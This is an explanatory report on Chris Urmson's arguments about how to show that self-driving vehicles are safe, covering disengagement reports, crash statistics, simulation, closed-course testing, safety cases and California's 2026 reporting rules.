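# Chris Urmson on disengagements, road miles and simulation as evidence that self-driving vehicles are safe

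## Urmson's position and the problem of proving a self-driving vehicle safe

Chris Urmson is a Canadian roboticist who has worked on self-driving vehicles since the early 2000s and now heads Aurora, a company that runs driverless trucks in Texas. Since at least 2018 he has argued that the most quoted figures about self-driving vehicles, especially miles driven and the number of times a human had to take over, are poor evidence of safety. He thinks that no single figure can show whether a vehicle is safe, and that a developer has to build a case from several kinds of evidence.

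Urmson came to the question through robot racing, as technical director of Carnegie Mellon University's teams in three driverless-vehicle contests held by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to *Driven*, a profile published by Index Ventures, an investor in Aurora, the team's converted Humvee went farther than any rival in 2004 but got stuck after about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. The team finished second in 2005 and won in 2007, when the contest moved to a disused air base with traffic and road rules. From 2009 to 2016 Urmson led Google's self-driving car programme, which later became Waymo. Google's founders first gave the programme two targets, 100,000 miles on public roads and 1,000 miles on especially difficult roads, and the team met both within 18 months.

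Urmson founded Aurora in early 2017 with Sterling Anderson, who had run Tesla's Autopilot programme, and Drew Bagnell, who came from Uber (Urmson, 2023). The company makes the Aurora Driver, a system of software, sensors and computer that it fits to trucks and earlier fitted to cars. Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025. About six months later, Heavy Duty Trucking reported, it opened a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso. By the end of June 2026, the trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles without a collision that the company attributes to the Aurora Driver, according to Aurora (2026).

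In this report, driverless miles are miles on public roads during which no human in the vehicle is responsible for the driving, though someone may ride along. In February 2026 Aurora told shareholders that its next trucks would run without a "partner-requested observer", so at least some of the earlier ones evidently carried one.

### Why crash statistics come too late

The vehicle that won in 2007 had to work for 60 miles. In *Chris Urmson*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Urmson said he now wanted a vehicle to work for half a million miles, which he called "a different game". The difference is partly in the engineering and partly in proving the vehicle safe, which is hard because the crashes that matter most hardly ever happen.

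Urmson put the American average at one death per 85 million miles. Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles are about 0.5% of that distance. If the Aurora Driver were as dangerous as the average, it would have about a 99.5% chance of covering 440,000 miles without a death. If it were ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be about 95%. The average covers all vehicles and roads, so it is only a rough benchmark for trucks on Texas interstates. Minor crashes are more common, so their rate can be measured over fewer miles, but a low rate of minor crashes does not by itself establish a low rate of deaths.

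A developer also cannot wait for crash data before deciding, because data on a driverless truck exist only after it has driven without a safety driver, the trained person who sits at the controls of a test vehicle and takes over when needed. Miles with a safety driver cannot replace those data, because that person steps in at the moments that might have ended in a crash, and the record reflects the human and the machine together. The system also keeps changing. In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation with new software, new hardware and a new model of truck. The company finished its safety argument for the new truck before running it with nobody behind the wheel, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. Aurora had to decide again whether to run without a safety driver, and the older trucks' road record applied only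 partly to the new one.

Urmson told Fridman that about 37,000 people had died on American roads in the previous year. If self-driving vehicles are safer than human drivers, each year of delay leads to more deaths, but so would launching them before they are safer.

Personal experience does not solve this problem. Urmson gave the example of a commuter with a driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but needs constant supervision. At 60 miles a day for 30 days, the commuter covers 1,800 miles without trouble and starts to trust the system, though 1,800 miles is "a drop in the bucket" compared with 85 million. The same arithmetic applies to a test ride by a journalist or regulator.

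By Urmson's own reasoning, Aurora's choice of trucks has made safety even harder to prove. In 2019 he favoured starting in towns, where vehicles move slowly and difficult encounters are common, so that engineers learn quickly and at low risk. On a freeway such encounters are rarer, and a truck with a 70,000-pound load at 70 miles an hour does terrible damage when something goes wrong. Anderson argued for trucks on commercial grounds. According to Index Ventures, Urmson resisted at first but came to believe that a system able to drive heavy trucks safely at highway speed could drive anything.

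### What counts as safe, and what counts as evidence

Urmson has used two different standards of safety. In the 2019 interview, he said a self-driving vehicle should be at least as safe as one with a human driver. In his 2023 testimony, the standard was "acceptably safe", meaning that the developer has reduced the risk far enough for everyday use, though some risk remains that no amount of checking can remove. A truck could meet the first standard but not the second if it crashed less than people did overall but reliably failed to see motorcycles, because few regulators would accept it.

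Either standard applies only within an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer has designed the system. A truck that is safe on a dry interstate may be unsafe on an icy one. With that limit in mind, developers and regulators have five main kinds of evidence to draw on:

- Counts of disengagements, which are switches from self-driving to manual control during a test, made by the system or by the human behind the wheel. Until its 2026 rules California required companies to file them, along with their test miles, in an annual disengagement report.
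- Road miles and crash rates, which describe how the vehicle fared in real traffic. They bear on the comparative standard only beside a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, counted in the same way.
- Virtual tests, in which engineers run the driving software in a simulated traffic situation and grade its response. A related method, counterfactual simulation, replays a recorded event to estimate what would have happened if, for example, the safety driver had not taken over.
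- Closed-course tests, with a real vehicle on a private track, where staff can stage dangerous situations.
- The safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can draw on all the others.

The value of any safety test depends heavily on scenario coverage, the share of the situations a vehicle could meet in its operational design domain that the tests represent. A perfect score on a thousand situations is weak evidence of safety if they don't include the ones that commonly lead to crashes.

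### The answer Urmson gave in 2019

Fridman asked how Aurora would show the world that its system was safe. Urmson replied that "there isn't a soundbite answer" and described an argument with two layers.

The lower layer concerns how the company did the work. Here Urmson named functional safety, a discipline in which engineers work out what harm each fault could cause and document how the design deals with it. Anyone who accepts the company's account of this process can have some confidence that the engineers were thorough. But thorough engineers can still build a vehicle that drives badly, so the upper layer has to show "statistically", as far as the company can, that the vehicle's capabilities work as intended. Urmson wanted to do this with a mixture of simulation, tests of separate components and smaller parts of the problem, and some data from the road. He listed road data last and gave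 it no special rank.

An argument like that is too long and too technical for most of the public to check. Urmson proposed persuading what he called "trusted nodes", chiefly the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and other federal and state bodies. He reasoned that these bodies act in the public interest and people trust them, so a company that can show them enough work to convince them is "in a pretty good place".

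This part of Urmson's answer relies on institutions that may not play the role he gave them. Under American law, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they don't have to convince any federal official before a launch. In his 2023 testimony, Urmson supported keeping that arrangement, with companies using safety cases to decide for themselves. Aurora met Texas's transport and public safety departments before it put vehicles on the state's roads, and it has briefed them since. But a briefing is weaker than what he described in 2019, because a regulator who has only heard a company's account may not have tested it. If the regulator hasn't, the public is trusting it on the basis of a check that nobody made.

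Fridman noted that disengagement counts, which Urmson had already criticised to California's regulator, tend to become a marketing exercise. He also asked whether any metric other than deaths could demonstrate safety. Urmson thought it was possible, but said "it won't be just one number". He then sketched two ways of getting useful numbers from events more frequent than fatal crashes.

### Comparing failure rates task by task

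One way to show that a self-driving vehicle is safe is to break driving into tasks, such as detecting traffic lights or turning left across oncoming traffic, estimate how often people fail at each, and show that the machine fails less often. Because a car makes many left turns for every crash, this method produces evidence faster than counting crashes does.

A million miles of driving can provide strong evidence about left turns but almost none about deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers misjudge one left turn in 20,000, forcing an oncoming car to brake hard, and that a car makes a left turn every five miles. Humans then make one bad turn per 100,000 miles, which is 850 times as often as they have a fatal crash at Urmson's rate. Over a million miles, a human driver would make about ten bad turns. If the self-driving car makes two, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a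 driver with the human error rate would have only about a 0.3% chance of making two or fewer.

All this assumes that somebody can measure the human failure rate, which is hard. A driver who runs a red light at an empty junction leaves no police report or insurance claim. Researchers would have to watch junctions or put instruments in people's cars, and define failure in a way that applies equally to software. They would also have to decide which drivers to measure, since including drunk and exhausted ones makes the benchmark easier to beat. The turns made by the software and by humans would need to be equally difficult, or the comparison would be biased toward whichever had the easier junctions.

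Urmson wanted the machine to do better than people on the individual tasks, and there is a good reason to insist on every one of them. Let the machine in the example be much better than people at traffic lights but worse at left turns, and suppose that one missed light in 100, and one bad turn in 20, injures someone:

| Invented figures, per million miles | Human driver | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Missed red lights | 20 | 5 |
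| Bad left turns | 10 | 20 |
| All failures | 30 | 25 |
| Injuries that follow | 0.7 | 1.05 |

The machine fails less often but hurts more people, so a developer who accepts a worse score on any task needs to know how often each kind of failure leads to harm. A developer whose machine beats people on every task can skip that calculation, provided that the list of tasks is complete and the machine's failures are no more harmful than a person's. Neither condition is safe to assume. A person who misjudges a gap usually notices halfway through and brakes, whereas software that has not detected the oncoming car will not brake for it. Some failures, such as a computer fault at speed, have no human counterpart, so there is no human rate to compare them with.

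### The event pyramid

Urmson's other proposal was a way to estimate harm from failures. He explained that aviation safety specialists picture events as a pyramid, with crashes at the top and injuries, near misses and breaches of operating procedure below. They then model statistically how the less severe events relate to the more severe ones. He thought the makers of self-driving vehicles could do something similar, because an event that happens once in 85 million miles is hard to compare directly even across the whole United States. He said people ultimately care about lives and injuries, and then about the cost of repairs; the lower layers matter because they help predict these outcomes.

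Suppose that human truck drivers on some route have one fatal crash and 10,000 near misses per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet drives 500,000 miles there and has 20 near misses, while human drivers would have had about 50. The fleet has no fatal crashes, but human drivers would probably have had none over that distance either, so this doesn't show whether the fleet is safer. Its near misses can be used to estimate its rate of fatal crashes. If the fleet, like human drivers, has one fatal crash for every 10,000 near misses, it should have one per 250 million miles, which would make it two and a half times as safe as the human drivers.

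This estimate assumes that the ratio for human drivers also applies to the machine. Human drivers' near misses and fatal crashes may share causes such as inattention or following too closely. A machine's attention does not lapse and it keeps its distance, so it may avoid most ordinary near misses and yet, on rare occasions, fail to recognise a stopped vehicle and hit it without braking. If the machine's true ratio were one fatal crash per 2,000 near misses, the same 20 observed near misses would imply a death every 50 million miles, twice the human rate.

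Urmson spoke of building a model, which means estimating the ratio instead of assuming it. For self-driving vehicles, that estimate requires a fair number of severe crashes, and the pyramid was proposed because those crashes were lacking. Companies could pool their records, though a ratio for one firm's city taxis may not hold for another's trucks. They could also examine near misses one at a time and ask whether the same fault would have killed someone if the other car had been a little closer or faster. This is slower than counting, but it directly tests whether near misses and fatal crashes share a cause. Disengagements could form the bottom layer of such a pyramid, since test fleets log many of them, but whether they belong there depends on why the human or the system ended self-driving in each case.

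## Counts of disengagements

Whether a disengagement indicates danger depends on why it happened, and California's rule tried to count only the serious cases. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of self-driving mode when the vehicle or its driver had detected a failure of the technology, or when safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Switching the system off to go to lunch did not count. For vehicles without a driver, the definition covered switching the system off when someone's safety required it.

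In their annual reports to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), companies gave the type of road for each disengagement, the cause in plain language, and whether a human or the system had started the switch to manual control. They also reported test miles by vehicle and month. Anyone could divide disengagements by miles, and the press used the result to rank the companies.

The phrase "safe operation requires" leaves a lot to the company's judgement. For example, it is unclear whether safety requires a driver to take over near a cyclist if the car would probably have coped. Companies interpreted the phrase very differently in the reports published in January 2016. According to Brad Templeton, who had earlier worked on Google's car, Google left out most of its takeovers as inconsequential (*Google releases detailed intervention rates*, 2016). Bosch reported 2.5 disengagements per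 mile without saying what kind. Tesla reported none, presumably because it did not regard its system as truly autonomous.

### Urmson's objections

In *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* (September 2018), Urmson argued that both too few and too many disengagements are bad signs. Engineers test vehicles on the road to find situations that the software handles badly, so a fleet that hardly ever needs its safety drivers is probably driving where engineers can learn little. Too many disengagements, particularly in similar situations, suggest that the system is not learning. He warned against minimising disengagements merely because California publishes them.

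In *Defining Progress in 2020*, published that January, Urmson (2020) also objected that the industry had no clear definition of a disengagement, and that the rate means little while a company keeps adding abilities and moving to harder roads. He asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry, empty place were comparable with 100 miles in Pittsburgh.

Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, thought companies were already avoiding hard tests. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he wrote that they choose demonstration routes carefully and stay away from cyclists and pedestrians to keep disengagements down. He also said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users.

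If a low count and a high count are both bad signs, as Urmson argued, a company can explain away any figure. His answer was to look at causes, and Aurora sorted its disengagements into two types.

A "policy" disengagement happens when the safety driver takes over in advance, under a standing instruction, because Aurora has not yet taught the system to handle the situation ahead. Aurora's drivers used to do this before unprotected left turns, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Aurora withdrew that instruction once the system could make the turn, so the remaining instructions cover what the system can't yet do.

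A "reactionary" disengagement is unplanned. The driver takes over because the system seems about to do something unsafe, such as a badly timed lane change, or because the driver dislikes how it drives. Engineers look for the cause and turn the event into virtual tests for later versions of the software.

Adding policy and reactionary disengagements together hides most of what Aurora learned from them. Withdrawing the left-turn instruction removes a policy disengagement at every such turn, but it also lets the system attempt a manoeuvre it may get wrong, so reactionary disengagements may rise. It isn't clear that the legal definition covered policy disengagements, since a driver who takes over well before a turn is hardly taking "immediate" control. Urmson judged progress by whether the same mistakes keep coming back, which is sensible, but outsiders would need much more than an annual total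 to apply that test.

### How the rate can rise while the software improves

Suppose that a company drives 10,000 test miles in each of two years, with these invented results:

| | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, highway | 9,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Year one, city | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Year one, all roads | 10,000 | 49 | 4.9 |
| Year two, highway | 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
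| Year two, city | 8,000 | 160 | 20 |
| Year two, all roads | 10,000 | 161 | 16.1 |

The disengagement rate halved on both kinds of road, but the overall rate more than tripled because the company moved most of its testing into the city. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Holding the mix of roads constant corrects for it. On the first year's mix, the second year's software would have had 4.5 disengagements on the highway and 20 in the city, or 2.45 per 1,000 miles, half the first year's 4.9.

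California required companies to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so readers could not calculate a separate rate for city driving. A company could also lower its overall rate by driving more on highways, without changing its software.

### Aurora and Cruise in the 2019 filings

Aurora's software may have improved in 2019 by more than its disengagement rate suggests. Urmson (2020), in *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, reported 39,729 miles on California's public roads, 26,300 of them driven by humans. The rate was 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 self-driven miles, down from 11.5 the year before. He said that in a typical mile the cars met about three times as many vehicles as in 2018 and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. A roughly unchanged rate on much busier streets would suggest better software. But the fall from 11.5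 is not evidence of improvement by itself, because Aurora had only 142 disengagements in about 13,400 self-driven miles, and chance alone could easily put the rate anywhere from 9 to 12.5.

Cruise drove 831,040 miles in the same year with 68 disengagements, according to VentureBeat, or 0.082 per 1,000 miles. Aurora's disengagement rate was about 130 times as high.

But Cruise later fared worse than Aurora. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, and its owner, General Motors,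 stopped funding it. Aurora now runs trucks in Texas with nobody at the wheel.

Comparing these two companies proves little. Four years passed between the filing and the crash, and Cruise lost its permit partly because of how it had described the crash to officials, which no driving statistic could have predicted. Aurora, meanwhile, moved from cars in Palo Alto to trucks on interstates. A defender of the count can also cite Waymo, which had a rate of 0.076 in 2019 and went on to drive 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

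The other 2019 filings give better grounds for doubt, because some rates fell faster than the software could plausibly have improved. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported 0.055 disengagements per 1,000 miles, a lower rate than Waymo's, using four cars over 108,300 miles. Its rate a year earlier was 4.86, almost 90 times higher. Apple's rate fell from 872 to about 8.5, which was lower than Aurora's. Changes in routes or counting are more likely explanations than a hundredfold improvement in driving. Cruise attributed a sharp fall in its own rate during 2019 partly to revised testing procedures.

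### Was the objection self-serving?

Urmson had an obvious motive to attack a measure that made Aurora look bad, but companies with excellent figures also rejected it. Vogt did so in January 2020, and in February Waymo said the measure gave no "relevant insights" into its system's capabilities, VentureBeat reported.

Waymo had changed its mind within a year. Waymo (2019) had published a chart of its falling disengagement rate and said that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. The leaders also had their own interests at stake, since any company may prefer to disclose less, and Baidu had just beaten Waymo with four cars.

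Better evidence of Urmson's sincerity is that he made one of his main objections before he had a poor figure to excuse. In January 2016 he was still at Google, which in Templeton's view had an overwhelming lead over the other companies. *Humans Saved Google’s Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016) reports that he called Google's figures encouraging but warned that incidents might increase as the cars entered more complex environments.

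### From takeovers to likely collisions

Google also used disengagements in a better way in its report that month. The report listed 341 over 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015. In 272, the software detected a fault and handed over control. In the other 69, the driver took over for safety reasons. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator to see what the car would have done alone. The car would have hit something in 13 cases, two of which involved traffic cones, and Google judged that its software would have been at fault in ten of the 13.

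This is counterfactual simulation, and here it showed the opposite trend to the count of takeovers. Eight of the 13 likely contacts occurred in about 53,000 miles in 2014 and only five in about 370,000 miles in 2015, so the rate fell from one per 6,600 miles to one per 74,000. Templeton noted that safety takeovers as a whole were becoming more frequent, with 29 of the 69 in the last five months, which on its own would have suggested that the car was getting worse. But five events is a very small sample, and the true rate of likely contacts in 2015 could have been anywhere from one per 32,000 miles to one per 230,000.

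Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo runs such simulations. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and let it drive on for a few seconds. They then check whether the simulated car would have collided with any other road user, assuming everyone else moved as they really did.

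An overlap in the simulation may not mean there would have been a collision, because other people would have reacted to what the car did. For example, suppose the software starts slowing for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind appears to run into it, because its driver had no reason to brake in reality. So when there is an overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of human reactions, including a delay and limits on braking and swerving. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate how severe the impact would be.

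Waymo applied this method to 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, and found 29 simulated contacts. The study also counted 18 real contacts, over a record that included some driverless operation. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car from behind. Fourteen of the simulated contacts were angled collisions, such as one car turning across another's path. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated, so a record of real contacts alone would not have included them, because safety drivers had prevented them.

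The study also gives a rough idea of how much the count depends on the definition of a disengagement. Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of self-driving mode, for any reason, and found that more than 99.9% led to no contact in simulation. The 29 simulated contacts therefore came from under 0.1% of disengagements, which implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least 4.7 per 1,000 miles. Waymo's rate in California that year, under the narrower legal definition, was about 60 times lower. The roads also differed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

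Waymo mostly acknowledges the limits of its method. The reaction models are proprietary, and each produces a single response, although some real drivers would have reacted more slowly and crashed. Counting only simulated contacts also leaves out near misses. In his 2020 article *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says he thinks companies should count cases such as a car that would have missed a pedestrian by one inch.

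Aurora later adopted a similar measure, a kind of intervention rate. Before its driverless launch, it reported an Autonomy Performance Indicator to investors: the percentage of commercially representative miles that its trucks drove without needing help from a person on board or at the roadside. Aurora did not count help that its own analysis, including simulation, found unnecessary. Restricting the indicator to representative miles partly addresses Urmson's complaint about comparing easy roads with hard ones. His complaint about definitions still applies, because Aurora decides which help was necessary.

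### The human in the measurement

A simulation of this kind begins with a takeover, and safety drivers don't always take over when they should. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, partly because it depends on the safety driver as well as the car. Nervous drivers intervene needlessly, and sometimes a danger passes by luck without the driver or the system noticing it. These errors also change over time, because drivers may trust the software more and pay less attention as it improves.

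Suppose the software causes 100 dangerous situations in one year and the safety drivers catch 90 of them. The next year it causes 80, but the drivers have relaxed and catch only 60. Disengagements have fallen by a third, while uncaught dangerous situations have doubled, from 10 to 20.

Zhao and colleagues also object to extending a downward trend into the future. They had earlier fitted software reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data, and they consider the forecasts useful for planning tests. But safety depends on the version now on the road. An update can make the software worse, and a forecast based on earlier versions will not reflect this until new failures appear.

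Koopman was more worried about public safety during testing. A company that wants a low count has a reason to tell its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. In his hypothetical example, a driver lets the car run a red light late at night because nobody is around and a takeover would add to the count. He wanted California to drop the disengagement reports and ask how safely companies test their vehicles. He named crashes as one suitable measure, left it to the industry to propose others, and recommended a safety case for the human supervision of road tests.

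Still, Koopman conceded that disengagements were really the only available measure of progress because developers were so secretive. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* called the disengagement reports a "unique glimpse" of how much each company tested, where, and what went wrong. Very large differences in the counts may also be informative. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" but said that only Waymo's and Cruise's numbers suggested real capability. A car that truly needs a human to take over every mile is not ready to drive alone, though rarely needing one does not necessarily mean it is ready.

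### The repeal of April 2026

California abolished disengagement reports on 28 April 2026, under rules that also set minimum test mileages and require companies to describe a safety case. Aurora welcomed the rules, which opened the state to heavy self-driving trucks, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

In December 2025, after companies and others had commented on an earlier draft, the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* backed replacing disengagement reports. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepted the argument, made largely by the industry, that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons and that the count is therefore a poor guide to safety. It also said that the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation", including routine ones, but the rule's text was narrower than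 that. If companies were reporting too much, the department could have clarified the definition instead of abolishing the reports.

Four kinds of report replace the old one:

- System failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilisations, when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
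- Hard braking by test vehicles in self-driving mode on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The vehicle must slow by at least 3 metres per second, about 7 miles per hour, and brake harder than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second.
- Miles driven in self-driving mode.

In some respects the department will know more than before. The old reports covered only vehicles on testing permits, whereas all the new ones except those on hard braking also cover vehicles in commercial service, according to the California State Assembly. The department used to learn about stranded robotaxis from the news and social media. Some stoppages will probably still go unreported. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, but any car that eventually drove on by itself would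 not have met the definition of an immobilisation.

Takeovers without a malfunction are a more serious omission. The California DMV says companies need not report a test driver's takeover unless the driver was responding to a system failure. The definition of such a failure refers to a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis". Suppose every sensor and computer is working, but the software misjudges a gap and begins to turn in front of an oncoming car, and the safety driver grabs the wheel. One could argue that software that misjudges gaps is malfunctioning, but the company could plausibly treat this as an isolated error and report nothing. If the driver did the braking, the hard-braking rule wouldn't cover it either.

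All 13 of the likely contacts Google found were among the 69 takeovers by drivers. Under the new rules, Google would still have to report faults like the other 272, but it could probably leave out many of the 69. The department can demand details of a particular incident only if it knows the incident happened.

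## Simulation, closed-course tests and the safety case

Aurora's *Virtual Testing* (2020) describes how a disengagement or other road event becomes a virtual test. Suppose that a cyclist passes very close to the vehicle. Someone flags the event, and specialists go through the recording and label what was really there, for example a bicyclist moving at 3 miles per hour. Engineers can then build several kinds of test from such recordings:

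- In a perception test, they give new software the recorded sensor data and check whether it detects the cyclist and gets the speed right.
- In a manual driving evaluation, they compare the software's plan with what an expert human driver did, such as when the driver began a right turn.
- In a simulation, they rebuild the scene as a virtual model that they can change.

Engineers can create many simulations from a single event. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of slides by Aurora's chief safety officer (Beuse, 2024), gives the example of a truck approaching a vehicle stopped in its lane. The engineers move the stopped vehicle, put cones on one or both sides, add traffic or bend the road. They grade each run by comparing the truck's response with a minimum expected response.

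Aurora uses the results to help decide which software to accept. Engineers can't merge new code until it passes all the relevant tests. In 2020 Aurora applied a looser standard to whole versions, judging a version to be performing better if it passed more tests than its predecessors. That standard works only if the tests matter equally, since a new version might handle ten awkward merges better but start failing to detect stopped vehicles. By 2021 Aurora was weighting the results by how likely each situation was and how severe the outcome could be, which largely deals with this problem.

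Aurora's engineers create dangerous situations that never appear in its recordings by using a list of crash types that NHTSA compiled from police-reported collisions. Urmson told Congress in 2023 that Aurora was creating tens of thousands of tests from these crash types and from rare events its trucks had encountered.

### What closed-course tests add

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the driverless launch, uses the example of pedestrians lying in a traffic lane to show why Aurora also tests on closed courses. They are hard to see, and Aurora's vehicles had not encountered any on public roads. On a track, staff could record people lying along the lane, across it and diagonally.

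Aurora uses these recordings to train and evaluate the software. If the same poses serve both purposes, a pass may only show that the software has learned those poses. A test with poses kept out of the training data would be stronger evidence.

Engineers can also use the track to check whether the simulator is accurate. They can stage the same event on the track and in simulation, then compare when the truck detects the obstacle and where it stops. If the simulated truck stops 20 feet shorter than the real one, some of its near misses would be crashes on the road, and running more simulations would not reveal the error. Aurora says that it grounds its simulations in track data, but its account of track testing has no figure for how closely the two agree, so outsiders have to take the simulator's accuracy largely on trust.

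Neither simulation nor closed-course testing fully reproduces how other people behave. Aurora still tests on public roads partly to learn how drivers react to its trucks, for instance whether they understand that a truck is about to merge.

### Billions of equivalent miles

Urmson has often used large numbers to describe virtual testing. In January 2020 he estimated that one virtual mile could be as informative as 1,000 miles on the open road. The next month he reported that Aurora had reached more than 735,000 tests a day in 2019, over 100 times the 2018 figure. In its January article, Aurora had written of "millions" a day. Aurora also counted small checks of individual pieces of code as "virtual testing" there, so a test in these totals was not necessarily a simulated drive.

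In June 2021, Urmson reported virtual testing in miles rather than number of tests. He wrote in *Thoughts on a wild year and behind-the-scenes milestones* (Urmson, 2021) that virtual testing between 2017 and 2020 had been equivalent to over 3 billion real-world miles, and that the total had since passed 5 billion and was growing by about 22 million a day.

According to a footnote, the tests concentrate on interactions that are infrequent in ordinary driving, and Aurora converts the tests to road miles by estimating how often each interaction would occur on the road. If a car cuts in abruptly once every 1,000 miles, for example, one cut-in test would presumably count as 1,000 miles. Aurora called its estimate conservative but did not publish the frequencies it used.

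This equivalence holds only for the interaction under test. A thousand real miles contain a cut-in and whatever else happens on the way, including events that no engineer thought to simulate. At 735,000 tests a day, Aurora could accumulate 5 billion equivalent miles in a week by testing only cut-ins. Many of those tests would be variations on the same few events, so engineers would learn less from them than from the same number of separate encounters.

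It is also unclear how many road miles each virtual mile represents. In the 2021 article Urmson mentioned driving "over a million virtual miles a day". If he meant simulated distance, 22 million equivalent miles a day would make each virtual mile equal to at most 22 road miles, far fewer than 1,000. He may have been speaking loosely.

Counting equivalent miles therefore has much of the problem Urmson saw in counting road miles. He had objected that the value of a road mile depends on where the vehicle drives it, and the value of an equivalent mile depends on a conversion rate that outsiders can't check. He also didn't say how many simulated crashes there were. At his rate of one death per 85 million miles, human drivers would have about 59 deaths in 5 billion miles, but there is no comparable result for the Aurora Driver. However, he offered the 5 billion miles as a sign of how fast development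 was going and did not say that they proved the trucks safe.

### How one missing scenario can dominate the risk

A better way to use virtual tests is to estimate the crash rate from its parts:

Crash rate = sum over all scenarios of (how often each occurs × chance of a crash in it)

In this invented example, a self-driving truck's engineers have tested the first three scenarios but have never thought of the fourth, a lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade that sticks out beyond its trailer.

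| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash in each | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in abruptly | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Debris in the lane | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.01 |
| Vehicle stopped in the lane | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 |
| Overhanging blade (untested) | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.10 |
| All | 1,252 | | 0.13 |

The engineers would expect one crash every 33 million miles based on the tested scenarios, but the true rate is one every 7.7 million. Their tests represent 99.8% of the truck's encounters but less than a quarter of its crashes, so a high figure for scenario coverage can be misleading when it counts common and rare situations alike. Even perfect performance in the first three scenarios would cut the crash rate by only 23%.

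By the same formula, engineers need about 300,000 cut-ins without a crash to be 95% confident that the chance of a crash in a cut-in is below 1 in 100,000. Encountering that many on the road would take 300 million miles, but a company running 735,000 simulated tests a day could finish them in less than half a day. This assumes that the simulator is accurate and that the simulated cut-ins have the same mix of speeds and distances as real ones.

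The frequencies in the second column have to come from real driving rather than simulation. Aurora had a small fleet, but in 2021 it was also using road data from a partner whose vehicles drove more than 7.5 billion miles a year.

The fourth row, scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe, is the hardest to deal with. Following an international standard, Aurora sorts scenarios by whether its engineers know about them and whether the system can handle them safely. Icy roads are known to be unsafe, so Aurora does not send driverless trucks out on them. Aurora gives a turbine blade as an example of what could be unknown and unsafe for a developer that had never considered oversized loads, although its own trucks have met such loads and can respond to them. Engineers look for unknown dangers by brainstorming, simulating, and testing on tracks and roads. Although they can't count the dangers they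 haven't found, they can count how often they still encounter something unexpected on the road. If this happens less often while the trucks keep driving varied routes, the list of known dangers is probably becoming more complete.

### The fatal crashes between Dallas and Houston

Aurora also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes that had happened on its first driverless route. Beuse (2023), in *Preventing fatal collisions*, says that the company examined collisions between 2018 and 2022 that involved heavy trucks with human drivers, and recreated them from the available data. In 29 instances the Aurora Driver could have been operating the vehicle that set off the collision, and Aurora concluded that it would have prevented all 29. Three months earlier, Urmson had told Congress that if the Aurora Driver had been driving, "none of these fatal collisions would have occurred".

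The software would plausibly have avoided most of these crashes, since a computer does not fall asleep or look at a phone. But Beuse doesn't say how many crashes Aurora examined, so readers cannot calculate what share of the route's fatal crashes the 29 represent. The 29 would include a crash in which a car swerved into a truck's path only if the Aurora Driver could have been driving the car. Even for crashes of the kind studied, no failures in 29 crashes is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Aurora also varied the speeds and positions in these crashes and reported "consistently strong performance". The number of failures among those variations would have been more informative.

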